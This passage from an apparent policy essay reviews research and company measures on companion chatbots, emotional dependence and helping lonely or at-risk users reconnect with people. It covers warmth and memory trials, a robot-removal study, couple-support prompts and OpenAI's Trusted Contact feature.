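Making a chatbot clearly colder seems to have fewer drawbacks than companies might fear. Participants found the warm and cold versions equally helpful, and they came to like the cold ones more as the weeks passed. But about 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

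Limiting memory has less support. Participants whose version could draw on their earlier chats rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without access. Memory had little effect on attachment, though it made the AI seem slightly more like a friend. Warm versions seemed more personal even without access to earlier chats. This is some evidence against relying on the memory limits in the New York and California laws, but a month of short chats can't show the effect of two years of shared history.

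Talking about personal matters increased reliance on the AI by 8.6 points, about three times as much as warmth did. Even a cold chatbot could become a habit for someone who tells it their troubles every evening. None of the five versions tried to direct people to anyone else, so the trial shows what to avoid when designing a chatbot to lead users back to people, but not whether such a chatbot would work. Its participants were a cross-section of British adults, and a lonely person might respond more strongly to both warmth and coldness.

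### Taking a robot away

Meng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Usability*, tested whether a robot meant to prepare children for human company does so. They recruited families of autistic children aged 5 to 10 who had owned a Qrobot, a talking home robot, for up to three months. They randomly chose which families would give it up for eight weeks. Forty children completed the study, 19 with the robot and 21 without.

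The two groups began with similar scores for social motivation, meaning how much a child seeks out and enjoys company. After eight weeks, the children without a robot averaged 37.2 and those who had kept theirs averaged 30.2. The children without one also did better at reading emotions from pictures of eyes (16.6 versus 13.3). One mother said her son had begun bringing her books and asking her to read. A boy who kept his robot could answer its questions about emotions but seemed unsure what to do when his sister cried.

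The children who kept their robot, however, became much less anxious. Their self-rated anxiety fell from 64 to 40, while anxiety barely changed among the children who lost theirs. A parent might reasonably prefer a calmer child to a more sociable one. The robot also scored 98 out of 100 for ease of use, so a company that measured only satisfaction would have thought everything was going well.

The study is small, and the parents who rated social motivation knew whether the robot was gone. They may have hoped for an improvement or spent more time with the child to make up for the loss. The results apply best to young children who live with an attentive adult, as the boy who went looking for a reader did. A teenager who is home alone when they lose a chatbot has no such person, and an adult may have turned to the chatbot after years of trying and failing to find company. Defenders of restriction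 can fairly cite the study as a case in which removal led to more human contact, but it offers little evidence about people who have no one to turn to.

### Moving support from the machine to a partner

Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, tried a more direct way to connect people through a chatbot. They added one to a group chat with each of 36 couples, whose partners joined from separate places. Every couple answered the same three questions about a nearly perfect day, a dream they had never pursued, and something people tend to miss about them.

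The researchers randomly assigned 12 couples to each of three versions. The first only asked the questions. The second added warmth, explanations and encouragement. The third did all this and then asked the listening partner, for example, what small thing they could do or say to make the other feel more supported.

Both encouraging versions led people to reveal more about themselves, but closeness rose significantly only with the third. Participants rated closeness by choosing one of seven pictures of two circles overlapping to different degrees. With the third version, partners mostly supported each other right after the chatbot asked them to. The chatbot's own kindness also had some effect, since couples with the second version showed each other more warmth than couples who got only the questions.

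Session length may explain part of the result. Sessions with the third version averaged 108 minutes, compared with 73 and 42 for the others, and the extra time talking about dreams could bring a couple closer without any special prompt. The researchers measured closeness straight after a single session. They advise caution because the effect was smaller than a study of this size can reliably detect.

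The participants were mostly dating couples in their twenties who already liked each other, had agreed to take part and kept to happy subjects. Daniel, by contrast, is alone with his chatbot, and Ruth hasn't agreed to anything. The method might work for a parent and teenager, or two old friends, who both want to talk but don't know how to begin. It also suggests that a chatbot meant to connect people should ask the other person for support instead of supplying all of it itself.

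### What OpenAI has introduced

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains an alert of the kind described above, which the company began to offer adults in May 2026. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and offers opening lines the user could use to reach out first. Trained staff then review the case. If they agree that the danger is serious, they send the contact a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in on the user, but includes none of the conversation.

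The design is thoughtful because the user chooses the person, gets a chance to speak first and can withdraw at any time. OpenAI aims to complete each review within an hour, which could become difficult if many people signed up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates from company data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If 1% of them had named a contact and the software flagged them all, the reviewers would get about one case a minute, day and night.

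At present the bigger problem may be that people don't know about the feature. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about it, and neither did a colleague who opened a new account. When the reporter asked ChatGPT about the feature by voice, it suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature did not yet work in voice conversations, and that in typed ones the chatbot "may" suggest it to someone in distress. A person who is already in distress may not be able to fill in a form.

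OpenAI also changed how ChatGPT replies by updating its default model in October 2025, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a 65% to 80% drop in replies that failed to meet the company's standards in sensitive conversations. For emotional dependence, the share of replies that met the standards rose from 50% to 97%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

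These figures describe the chatbot's replies, which OpenAI grades with other language models for breaches of its policy on unhealthy attachment. A user can receive replies that pass and still come back every night, so a score of 97% doesn't show that anyone became less dependent or phoned a friend. The test is still useful, because a reply that encourages isolation is bad whatever the user does next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card* explains that the company made emotional reliance part of its checks before release, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* added the first tests specifically for under-18s in 2026. ChatGPT may also suggest a break after long use.

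Character.AI dealt with the same worry about minors by ending their open-ended chats, which removed the conversation in which a bridge could have worked.

### When should the chatbot step in?

A chatbot that responded to every sad remark by directing the user to other people would soon annoy them. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests how hard it is to judge when to step in. The study analysed 114 Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults, excluding pure roleplay. It found at least one sign of excessive reliance, such as deferring to the chatbot on an important decision, in 63% of the conversations, but visible harm in only 10.5%.

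Seventy-two conversations had a warning sign and 12 showed harm. A chatbot that stepped in at the first sign would therefore interrupt at least five people who showed no harm for each one who did. Some harm never appears in a transcript, though, and people who donate their chats may not be typical. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a graduated response that depends on whether signs recur and combine. The chatbot might do nothing after a single late-night chat, ask about friends after a week of them, and offer a human helper if distress grows. Software could detect 12 of the 14 signs reasonably well, but it has to keep track of past conversations to detect a pattern, which is another reason strict limits on memory could backfire.

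### Who pays for a successful bridge?

When Daniel phones Ruth instead of chatting until one, the company loses two hours of use. If it judges its product by time spent and return visits, a chatbot that succeeds in leading him back to people looks like it is failing. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* distinguishes what people want in the moment from what they want for themselves, like a smoker who would love a cigarette but also wants to quit. Engagement measures record only what people want in the moment.

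How companies train models adds to the problem. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies usually learn what people like from single conversations, when warmth is most appealing. A month-long test would favour a less warm model.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to training for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That is the right aim, but OpenAI decides which time is beneficial, and outsiders can't see how.

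Shi and colleagues propose changing the incentives by law. The law would bar companies from using emotional conversations to raise engagement and require chatbots to tell users when a practical task has turned into emotional support. Large platforms would also have to publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use goes along with more loneliness and less human contact.

The audits are the most promising of these ideas, but a simple correlation wouldn't show what effect the chatbot had, since lonely people may use chatbots more in the first place. A better audit would randomly give half of a company's consenting new users the bridge features. Six months later, independent researchers could ask both groups how often they saw friends and how lonely they felt. Borrowing from the robot study, the researchers could also ask some volunteers to go without the chatbot for two weeks, with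 support available, to see whom they turned to.

Auditors should avoid counting referrals. A company could easily raise the count by having its chatbot mention friends in every third message, and users would learn to ignore these mentions, as people ignore cookie notices. For products that minors use, California could add a measure of users' contact with other people to the published summaries of the audits it already requires.

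### People with nobody to call

The most serious objection to these chatbots is that a referral is useless to someone who has no one to turn to. Telling a man whose wife has died and whose friends have moved away to "reach out to a loved one" may hurt him more than saying nothing. Poonsiriwong and colleagues admit that their designs assume "destinations that may not exist for all users".

The objection is right about some people but, as the survey by Ueda and colleagues suggested, probably not most. Many users have someone they could tell but are ashamed or don't want to bother them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who had loving parents, a best friend and a therapist, but confided her suicidal thoughts only to the chatbot before she died. A chatbot's suggestion to tell one of them, with help finding the words, is meant for people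 in this situation.

The feature might still fail. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden to others, and she doubts that a chatbot can overcome this belief. But members of peer support groups for people with suicidal thoughts said they would like to name a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. The feature may suit those who already know that talking to someone helps.

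Other people's relatives are the problem, and an alert could put a gay teenager with hostile parents in more danger. For some of the users in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study, a companion chatbot was the only one they could safely talk to about their gender or sexuality. One realised through those conversations that they were transgender, gained the confidence to come out and begin transitioning, and then decided to stop using the companion and live offline. No designer had planned this outcome, and an early push towards the family might have prevented it. Users should therefore choose whom to involve and when.

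For someone who has nobody, a chatbot can suggest people whose role is to listen, such as a befriending volunteer, a bereavement group or a lay counsellor. It could fill in any forms, find an evening bus and help the person practise a first phone call. If there is a waiting list, it should say so and keep talking to the person in the meantime, since sending them away before anyone else is available would only leave them lonelier. Companies could also pay for some of the volunteers' training so that their chatbots have somewhere to send people.
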